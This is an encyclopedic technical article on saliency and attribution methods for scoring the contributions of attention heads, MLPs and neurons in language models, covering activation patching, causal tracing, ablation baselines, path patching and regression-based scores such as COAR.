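# Saliency and attribution methods for locating component contributions in language models

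## Components, outputs and what counts as a contribution

Saliency and attribution methods score each part of a neural network by how much it contributes to the network's output. In a language model, the parts may be layers, attention heads, single neurons or groups of weights, and the output is usually how much more likely the model makes one next word than another. Researchers use the scores to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour, such as the few heads that copy a name from the start of a sentence to its end. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers define "contributes" in several ways, which can give the same head different scores on the same sentence.

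A component, in what follows, is any part that gets its own score. "Saliency score" and "attribution score" both mean the number itself.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector, so the vector at any token position is a running sum, known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $L$ as

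$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_l + \text{MLP}_l \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and the other terms are the outputs of the blocks.

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information between token positions. Each head computes a query from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value from the stream at each position up to and including the current one. It compares the query with each key and converts the results into attention weights with a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine where a head takes information from, and the values and output matrix determine what it passes on. Researchers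 can score a head's queries, keys, values and output separately.

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result to get each neuron's activation. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The running sum can therefore be split further, down to single neurons.

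After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one unnormalised score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because unembedding is linear, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) rewrites any token's logit as a sum with one term for each head, each MLP and the input embedding.

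For some purposes, the terms in that sum are an adequate measure of each component's contribution, but there are two problems with using them this way. A normalisation step rescales the stream just before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so the terms are separate only if one holds the factor fixed. The larger problem is that later components take the stream as their input, so a head in layer 3 changes what the heads in layer 9 add. The layer 3 head's own term is its direct effect on the output. Its indirect effect, which is whatever it does through later components, is included in their terms.

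Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into components. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, list the residual stream, heads, MLP blocks, neurons and features from sparse autoencoders as candidates. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers train them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Weights can also be components, as in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which scores pieces of weight matrices. The choice greatly affects the number of components. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single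 prompt of 1,024 tokens, because each neuron counts once per position.

### The output metric and the prompt pair

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this task indirect object identification and traced GPT-2 small's performance on it to 26 attention heads. The task has since become the usual test case for scoring methods. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes the resulting map of heads as the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, because people worked it out by hand, including the token positions and the role of each group of heads. It also warns that other models and tasks may not divide into such tidy groups.

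To score a component's contribution, a researcher first needs an output metric, a single number that captures the behaviour. For this task it is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it a mean probability of only 49%, because "the", "her" and many other words are also possible continuations. The logit difference doesn't measure competition from those words. It also doesn't register a component that raises both names equally, even though such a component may be the reason the model produces a name at all.

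The metric also affects whether contributions add up. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example in which the prompt contains an unclosed angle bracket, and the model assigns the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating (here, removing) one piece of an MLP weight matrix lowers this to 0.158, ablating another lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. In probability, the two separate losses sum to 0.69, which is more than the original 0.547. In log-odds, a kind of logit difference between the bracket and everything else, the separate losses are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint loss is 3.22, so they add almost exactly. This is only one example, but it suggests that some apparent interaction between components comes from the scale of measurement.

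Most methods also need a pair of prompts, a clean one that elicits the behaviour and a contrasting one that supplies replacement activations. Wang and colleagues built their contrasting prompts from three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave an apple to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name that identifies the right answer. If they had instead changed the second "John" in the clean prompt to "Mary", the sentence would still have a repeated name, and the right answer would flip to "John". A head that only detects that some name has occurred twice would behave much the same on both prompts, so it would score near zero. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* credits the three-name design with making the heads for duplicate names visible.

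In *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the contrasting input largely defines the task. If that input replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is narrower than producing the right name. A component's score is therefore always relative to a metric and, if the method uses one, a contrasting input, so a claim such as "head 9 in layer 9 matters" is incomplete without them.

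### One number for each component

Given components $c_1, \dots, c_N$, an output metric $F$ and an example $x$, the general problem is to assign each component a number that measures how much it contributed to $F(x)$.

Kramár and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, fill in "contributed" with an intervention. For a component $n$ and a prompt pair they define

$$I(n) = F\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{contrast}}))\big) - F(x_{\text{clean}})$$

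The "do" notation comes from causal inference and means overwriting the component's activation with its value on the contrasting prompt, then recomputing everything downstream. They average the result over many prompt pairs and take the absolute value. Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so that a positive score marks a component that helps. The sign matters because some components work against the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found two heads in the last layers of GPT-2 small whose direct contribution lowers the logit difference, and absolute values don't distinguish them from heads that raise it.

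In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ask the broader question of how removing any set of a model's $N$ components changes its output. They look for $N$ scores and a constant whose sums predict the output for all $2^N$ possible sets. These predictions can be exact only if the components' effects add, which they generally do not in a transformer. Every scoring method therefore loses some information, and the methods differ in what they keep.

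### From pixels and weights to internal parts

The word "saliency" has long been used for both the effect of an intervention and a derivative. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to shrink networks by deleting weights. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in the training objective when that weight is deleted, rather than making the common assumption that large weights are the important ones. Testing every deletion was too laborious, so they estimated the change from second derivatives.

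The better-known usage comes from computer vision. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of an image classifier's score for a class with respect to every pixel, and plotted the magnitudes as a "saliency map". In a linear model, a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function with these derivatives as its weights approximates it near any given image. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the method to language, with word vectors in place of pixels, and also reported a case where it went wrong. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network's saliency fell almost entirely on the second clause. Yet the network classified the sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so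 the first clause must have had a large effect.

For some years, saliency in language models still meant scores for input words. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) uses the term this way, and shows three derivative-based methods giving the words of one sentence different scores for the same prediction by the same model. Extending saliency from words to internal parts requires little technical change, because the calculation that yields derivatives for the input already passes through every internal activation. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) applies the term to a model's internal states during step-by-step reasoning. It defines saliency by intervention and then approximates it with first derivatives, which is close to the 1989 approach.

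### Four accounts, and what they cost

Current methods rest on four accounts of a contribution:

- The effect of replacement is the change in the metric when a researcher overwrites one component and reruns the rest of the model.
- A fitted coefficient is the component's weight in a linear model that predicts the metric across many runs, each with a random set of components removed.
- A derivative formula multiplies the change in a component's activation by the derivative of the metric with respect to it, or averages such derivatives along a path.
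- A share of the output is the portion that a component receives when fixed rules divide the metric's value among the components, usually so that the portions preserve the total.

Replacement effects and fitted coefficients are statistical scores, which a researcher estimates by changing components in a sample of model runs. The replacement effect for one component and one prompt pair is exact, but it becomes an estimate when the researcher averages over pairs to describe a behaviour. Derivative formulas and shares are closed-form scores, calculated from the activations, weights and derivatives of one or a few runs. Averaging a closed-form score over many prompts does not make it statistical in this sense, because the researcher never runs the model with the component changed.

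The compute these methods need is measured in passes through the model. A forward pass is one run from tokens to logits. A backward pass starts from the metric and applies the chain rule in reverse, layer by layer, to get the metric's derivative with respect to every activation at once. It takes roughly as much compute as one or two forward passes. Replacing components one at a time takes a forward pass for each, which means billions of passes per prompt pair for the neurons of Chinchilla 70B. The derivative formula that Kramár and colleagues study takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components there are. Shah and colleagues fitted their coefficients to between 50,000 and 200,000 random removals per image, on image classifiers with 2,306 to 82,944 components.

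A toy case shows how the accounts differ. Let the metric be the product of two components, $F = a \times b$. On the clean prompt, $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, so the output is 6, and both components are zero on the contrasting prompt. Attention contains such products because it multiplies weights by values. A positive score means the component helps.

| Account | Kind | Scores of $a$ and $b$ | Passes to score $N$ components on one prompt pair |
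|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacement | statistical | 6 and 6 | about $N$ forward |
| Fitted coefficient | statistical | 3 and 3, if each is absent half the time | one forward per random removal |
| Derivative formula | closed-form | 6 and 6 | two forward, one backward |
| Share of the output | closed-form | 3 and 3, if the rule splits products evenly | typically one forward, one backward |

Scores of 6 and 6 correctly predict that replacing either component eliminates the output, but they sum to twice the output. Scores of 3 and 3 have the right sum but understate the effect of replacing either component alone. The fitted coefficient also depends on how the removals are sampled. If each component is absent independently one time in ten, the coefficient rises to 5.4. The derivative formula matches the replacement effect exactly here only because $F$ is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed,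 and most of a transformer is not linear in this way.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Papers on all four accounts claim that their scores are "faithful", and they use the word for different properties.

Effect accuracy is how closely a component's score matches the measured effect of replacing that component. Barez and colleagues call this attribution faithfulness and propose to measure it by the correlation between scores and effects, or by the average gap between them. Circuit faithfulness belongs to a whole set of components. A circuit is a subset of components, or of the connections between them, that researchers propose as carrying out a behaviour, and it is faithful if the behaviour survives the replacement of everything outside it. Mueller and colleagues express this as a ratio,

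$$f = \frac{F(\text{circuit}) - F(\text{empty})}{F(\text{full model}) - F(\text{empty})}$$

where "empty" means the model with every component replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 that it matches the full model. They complain that even this narrower usage is overloaded, since some authors want only the components that help and others want every component with an effect, harmful ones included.

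Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the other. In the toy case, the score of 6 for $a$ has perfect effect accuracy, but a circuit made of $a$ alone, with $b$ replaced, outputs zero and has zero circuit faithfulness. Scores of the wrong size can still yield an excellent circuit if they rank the components correctly. Ding and Koehn use "faithfulness" differently, to mean whether scores stay the same under changes that should not affect the model's reasoning, such as replacing "nun" with "woman". Barez and colleagues classify that property under stability.

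## Replacing one component and rerunning the model

Activation patching directly measures the effect of replacement, $I(n)$. A researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value on the contrasting prompt, reruns the rest of the model, and averages the change in the metric over many prompt pairs. A negative average means the component was helping. A component that helps on half of the prompts and hurts equally on the rest scores zero. Kramár and colleagues apply the same formula to a set of components by overwriting all of them in one run.

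Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose a contrasting prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
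4. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say the MLP in layer 12, with the saved value. All later layers compute from the altered stream.
5. Record the metric again and subtract.
6. Repeat for the other components and prompt pairs.

The scores reflect only what differs between the two prompts. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the request for a location, so high scores mark components that deal with the landmark. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", high scores would mark components that track the language. For this reason, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, patches with two kinds of contrast, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content.

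### Breaking the behaviour or restoring it

The six steps above break a working run. Researchers call this noising, although it need not involve random noise. The steps can also be reversed to restore one clean activation in a run on the contrasting prompt, which researchers call denoising. The two methods can identify different components. Suppose the output depends on components A and B, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the contrasting one.

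| Circuit | Clean output | Contrasting output | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0, so the behaviour breaks | 0, so nothing changes |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1, so nothing changes | 1, so the behaviour returns |

Noising finds both parts of the AND circuit and neither part of the OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the activation is sufficient to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models (models that score other models' answers), uses the same labels for its noising and denoising modes.

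"Sufficient" can mislead here, because a late component's clean activation already includes the results of earlier computation. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still lacks a clean "Peace". Noising any one of the head, the neuron or the two word embeddings disrupts the answer.

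*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* gives the exact difference between the two measurements. Write $F(p, q)$ for the metric when the model runs on prompt $p$ but the component takes its value from prompt $q$, with $c$ for clean and $r$ for contrasting. Noising measures the loss $F(c,c) - F(c,r)$ and denoising measures the gain $F(r,c) - F(r,r)$. The loss exceeds the gain by

$$\text{INT} = F(c,c) - F(c,r) - F(r,c) + F(r,r)$$

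This interaction term is 1 for the AND circuit and −1 for the OR circuit. It is zero if the rest of the model responds linearly. Otherwise, its upper bound rises with how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far the change moves the activations that bypass the component, and how sharply the later layers curve.

The interaction term can be large enough to reorder the heads. For a task on subject and verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads from the two patching directions have a correlation of 0.996. For indirect object identification with three unrelated names as the contrast, the correlation is 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it falls to 0.15. Denoising gives almost no credit to the heads that detect a repeated name, because their signal has an effect only when other heads are also active. A researcher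 who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a whole class of components, and can't know in advance which class, because that depends on the circuit the experiment is meant to find. Tests on artificial models would mostly have missed this problem, because the interaction was zero throughout in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs.

### What to put in the component's place

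Replacement values can also come from sources other than the contrasting prompt. These alternatives measure different things, and most can put the model into states that no real text produces.

| Replacement | What the score measures | How it can leave familiar states |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | the loss of everything the component adds, including any constant part | the component may never output anything close to zero |
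| Mean over a dataset | the loss of whatever varies from prompt to prompt | an average of real activations may resemble none of them |
| Own value plus Gaussian noise | the loss from blurring the information, some of which may survive | no input produces the noisy vector |
| Value from a matched contrasting prompt | the effect of what differs between the two prompts | the value is real, but the other activations come from a different prompt |
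| Optimal constant | the smallest possible loss once the component carries no information about the prompt | training may produce a constant that no input would |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why these choices matter so much. Overwriting an activation deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a contradictory mixture that they never met in training. Li and Janson call this second kind of damage spoofing. To minimise it, they replace the component with the constant

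$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow a)),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered prediction departs from it. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. Drawing a replacement at random amounts to choosing among constants, and an average over constants cannot beat the best one. Any additional loss under zero ablation, mean ablation or a value from a random prompt must therefore come from spoofing.

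On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, most of the loss from replacing a typical component's output with zero, its value on a random prompt or its mean came from the choice of replacement value. For the median head or MLP, the constant that minimizes the loss caused 11.1% as much loss as zero, 17.7% as much as the random prompt's value and 33.0% as much as the mean. This optimal constant also ranked components most similarly to matched contrasting prompts, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

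These results are strong evidence against zero ablation, but the optimal constant isn't the right choice for every purpose. It requires training, for which Mueller and colleagues start from the mean and allow up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent. It also preserves anything the component contributes equally to every prompt in the task, so a head that always raises the logits of names could score near zero. With matched prompts, someone has to write pairs that line up token by token, and some behaviours have no natural counterpart to contrast with.

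### Causal tracing and the choices behind it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, the best-known early example of patching in language models, to study where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. In a second run, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, so that the model would often fail to predict "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

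Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the outputs of neighbouring MLP layers at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration while keeping the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their values from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept it. The same test on attention did not show this pattern. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact as the model processes the last token of the subject.

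The clear peak in the middle MLP layers depended partly on the method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) built 145 pairs of factual prompts and, instead of adding noise, swapped one subject for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The peak largely disappeared. It was two to five times as high under noise as under swapping, depending on how many layers they restored together. Restoring several layers together also inflated the peak. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Adjacent layers may do something together that none does alone, but a plot of windows can't show which layer is responsible.

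Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism being studied. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 small's name mover heads, which copy the answer to the end of the sentence, normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When the name was swapped instead, they attended as sharply as before, but to the other name. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers' attention recovered the whole logit difference after a swap and about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

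Even the choice of which word to change had large effects. When the second "John" was changed, patching single heads found at most one of the three name movers, whichever metric was used. When the first "John" and "Mary" were changed instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

The choice of metric can also hide components. Two heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely, but only one was detected when the metric was probability. Swapping had already lowered the right name's probability to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03. Detection required a drop of 0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022. The logit difference has no such lower bound, and using it detected both heads. Probability also distorts the size of positive effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point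 or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Both papers recommend the logit difference, but it can mislead too. In a denoising experiment, the contrasting prompt makes the wrong answer likely, so a patch that breaks the model will lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking each answer's logit separately shows whether this has happened.

Li and Janson later repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with another corruption, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise, and obtained more concentrated results. At the prompt's last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% for the best five-layer window under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise. Some of the small positive scores found across the model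 under noise are therefore probably artefacts.

A more precise trace still shows only where information takes effect. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that the places where restoration works may route or collect information, and distinguishes them from the weights where the information originates. Meng and colleagues therefore need evidence beyond the trace to conclude that the model stores information where it recalls it.

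### Direct, indirect and total effects

Patching studies use the terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" in two ways. Meng and colleagues took theirs from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that starts from a change in the input. Their total effect is the effect of the input noise on the answer (18.6 points), and a component's indirect effect is the part that passes through that component (8.7 points for the layer 15 state). The rest of this discussion follows the other usage, which starts from a change in the component. The total effect then includes all the direct and indirect effects of overwriting that component.

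Ordinary activation patching measures only a component's total effect. That total can be small even when the direct and indirect effects are large, because the two may have opposite signs. Kramár and colleagues report components whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of their total effects, so later layers cancelled most of the direct effects.

Path patching separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later components. To measure the direct effect, the researcher overwrites the head's output and fixes all later heads and MLPs at their outputs from the clean run, so the change can reach the logits only through the residual stream. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect. To test a single connection, the researcher passes the altered output to one later component and gives every other component the clean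 version.

Path patching can answer questions that ordinary patching leaves open. Suppose that overwriting head A changes the output, and that head B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B amplifies or dampens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching whole components can't distinguish these two cases, and that only the second has a direct path from A to the output. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit for indirect object identification.

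### Whether replacement is removal

The main argument for this account is that its score comes from running the model itself. The researcher changes one component, and the model's own nonlinear computation determines the result, with no approximation. The experiment can also refute a hypothesis about what a head does. Researchers who develop faster scores usually treat this score as the standard to match, as Kramár and colleagues do.

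The usual objection is that overwriting a component does not remove it, because later layers still read a value in its place. They learned to read that value only in combinations that occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that an intervention can produce an unnatural combination even when every replacement value comes from a real activation. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the origin. The same can happen for natural regions of any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

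A replacement that moves activations outside their natural region is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues worry that the unnatural state may instead activate a pathway the model never uses on real text, so that the experiment gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

One reply is to claim only that a score from a matched contrasting prompt measures the effect of switching a component from one real value to another. This effect is well defined whether or not anyone calls it removal. The worry about hidden pathways remains, and it has to be tested empirically. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested it on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They patched the residual stream at one token position, then reran each successful patch while restricting later MLP neurons to the ranges they cover in natural runs with the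 same answer. If the answer had depended on unnatural activity, this restriction should have removed most of the model's preference for it. That happened in 0.0% of successful full patches in all eleven combinations of model and task.

To see what the check could detect, Liu and Chen also planted hidden pathways in the models. The check detected 80% to 94% of the false successes when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Grant and colleagues' geometric argument is about such combinations. The experiment also replaced the whole stream at a position, which mixes fewer sources than replacing one head. It makes false successes from out-of-range neurons unlikely for standard patches on simple tasks, but does not rule out those from unnatural combinations.

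A different limitation would remain even if every patched state were natural. Patching one component at a time measures its effect while the rest of the model starts from the clean prompt, but researchers often reuse the number to predict what happens when several components change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show what such experiments can miss. Let $a$ be the output of an early head, with clean value $a_0$, and let the output of a later head be $b = ma + c$ whenever the model computes it normally. Overwriting the early head keeps $b = ma + c$, and overwriting the later head keeps $a = a_0$. The term

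$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is therefore zero in every run. Two theories of the circuit that differ by any multiple of this term fit all the single-head results equally well, but make different predictions for changing both heads at once. If the theories are cubic polynomials in the heads' outputs, single-head patching leaves 3 of the 10 coefficients undetermined for two heads, and 40 of the 56 for five.

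Real connections are not exactly linear, and in 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues found no case where single-component patching completely failed to detect a difference between cubic theories. They also tested whether the measured effect of a name mover head in GPT-2 small still holds after a change to one of the heads that influence it. They measured the name mover's effect on the logit difference, changed the other head, and measured the effect again with the same replacement values. The effect changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, and a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes, so the single-head score was safe to reuse for this connection. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

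## Fitting scores to many random removals

Replacing one component measures its effect while the rest of the model is intact. But a head may matter little while a second head can compensate for it, and a great deal once the second head is removed. Some researchers therefore want a score to reflect a component's contribution across many combinations of components. They remove many random sets of components, record the output each time, and fit one score per component to the results. This can take hundreds of thousands of model runs, so it helps to know first how much a researcher can learn from the activations alone.

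### Statistics of activations

The scores that take the least compute require no intervention. A researcher runs the model over a dataset and records statistics such as the average length (norm) of the vector each head adds to the residual stream, or the share of tokens on which each neuron fires. These statistics measure a component's activity, which is only correlated with its influence. A head can add a long vector in a direction that no later layer uses, and a neuron that fires on one token in a million may determine the model's answer whenever it fires. The statistics also don't depend on the output metric, so a head has the same norm on a given set of prompts whichever behaviour the researcher is studying.

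A more elaborate statistic comes from Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*. For 500 grade-school maths problems, Bouchaffra recorded the tokens to which each head gave its largest attention weights. The score of head $i$ is

$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} I(i;j)$$

where the entropy $H_i$ measures how much the head's choices vary across problems, and the mutual information $I(i;j)$ measures how much they reveal about the choices of another head $j$ in the same layer. Bouchaffra presents this as an approximate Shapley value, a way of sharing credit that comes from game theory. But the quantity being shared is the entropy of the attention patterns, and the model's output doesn't enter into it. Neither does the information that the head passes on.

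Another problem is that the formula adds the overlap between heads. A Shapley value would subtract it, because heads that make the same choices have less joint entropy than the sum of their separate entropies. In the first layer of the language model BERT, nearly every pair of heads also had a mutual information of 6.215. That is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 examples can give, so it probably reflects the sample size more than the heads.

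The score is still somewhat related to importance. When Bouchaffra removed the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for randomly chosen heads. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did less damage, which Bouchaffra could only find out by removing heads.

### Predicting the effect of removing any set

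Shah and colleagues predict the output on one example from a list of which components are present. They call the predicting function a component model and use a linear one,

$$g(m) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i m_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is present and 0 if it is removed. The coefficient $w_i$ is the component's score. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), has five steps:

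1. Choose a random set containing a fixed fraction of the components, between 2.5% and 10%, and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the model on the example and record the output metric, which is usually the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one.
3. Repeat with many new random sets.
4. Choose the scores and the constant $b$ that minimise the sum of squared differences between $g(m)$ and the recorded outputs.
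5. Draw further random sets, and measure the correlation between predicted and actual outputs on these.

The last step tests the scores on removals not used in the fit. Most of the experiments used image classifiers, but an appendix applies the method unchanged to two language models, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi-2.

| Model and data | Components | Runs per example | Share removed in the test | Correlation |
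|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

On ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four scores that take less compute. The best of the four was leave-one-out, which zeroes one component at a time and is the counterpart of activation patching for weights. Its correlation was 0.34, while COAR's was 0.65. The others were a derivative estimate of the leave-one-out effect and two scores based on integrated gradients, which average derivatives along a path between two inputs. The two integrated-gradients scores had low correlations on all three image classifiers in the study.

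Each test removal on ResNet-50 took out 1,136 filters at once. Based on squared correlations, COAR's scores account for about 42% of the variation between removals and leave-one-out scores for about 12%. COAR therefore leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, even though its scores were fitted for this purpose. Effects measured one component at a time are much worse at predicting what happens when a thousand are removed together.

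The comparison favours COAR in one respect, because COAR fits its regression to the same kind of removal that the test used. If the test had removed single filters, leave-one-out would have been perfect by definition. Extra compute does not fully explain COAR's advantage. On ResNet-50, COAR did better with 20,000 runs, a fifth of its usual sample, than leave-one-out did with about 22,720. On ResNet-18, cutting the sample to a fifth lowered COAR's correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65.

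The results for language models are harder to interpret. Over 1,000 stories, GPT-2's average correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.83 as the share of components removed rose from 1% to 5%. Over 500 questions, Phi-2's fell from 0.66 to 0.58. GPT-2 may be easier to predict because its metric averages over all the tokens in a story, while Phi-2's depends on a single answer. The appendix reports no baselines for these models, so leave-one-out might have done as well. COAR fits each example separately, so scoring the 1,000 stories took 200 million model runs.

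A COAR score depends on how much of the model is removed. Shah and colleagues fitted scores for ResNet-50 twice, once with 5% of the filters removed and once with 10%, and each set of scores predicted best when the fraction removed was close to the one used to fit it. The scores also have no fixed zero point. Every set in a sample contains the same number of components, so adding the same amount to all the scores and lowering $b$ to match leaves every fitted prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine only the differences between scores, and their common level depends on the regression software. This doesn't affect the correlations in the table, but it makes a single score unreliable as a measure of that component's absolute effect.

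Zeroing a thousand components together may cause a lot of what Li and Janson call spoofing, and COAR's scores would include that damage. Shah and colleagues claim only to predict the effect of the zeroing, and they report that the method also works with replacements other than zero.

### Comparing runs with and without a component

Kramár and colleagues use random sets without a regression. In each run they draw a prompt pair and overwrite each component, independently with probability $p$, with its value on the contrasting prompt. They record how much the metric changes. After many runs, the estimate for component $n$ is

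$$\hat{I}(n) = \text{mean change in runs that overwrote } n \;-\; \text{mean change in runs that did not}$$

Every run contributes to every component's estimate, because it either overwrote that component or left it alone. The other components are equally likely to be overwritten in both groups of runs, so their separate effects cancel on average. If components do not interact, the estimator is unbiased, meaning its expected value is $I(n)$, the effect of replacing $n$ alone.

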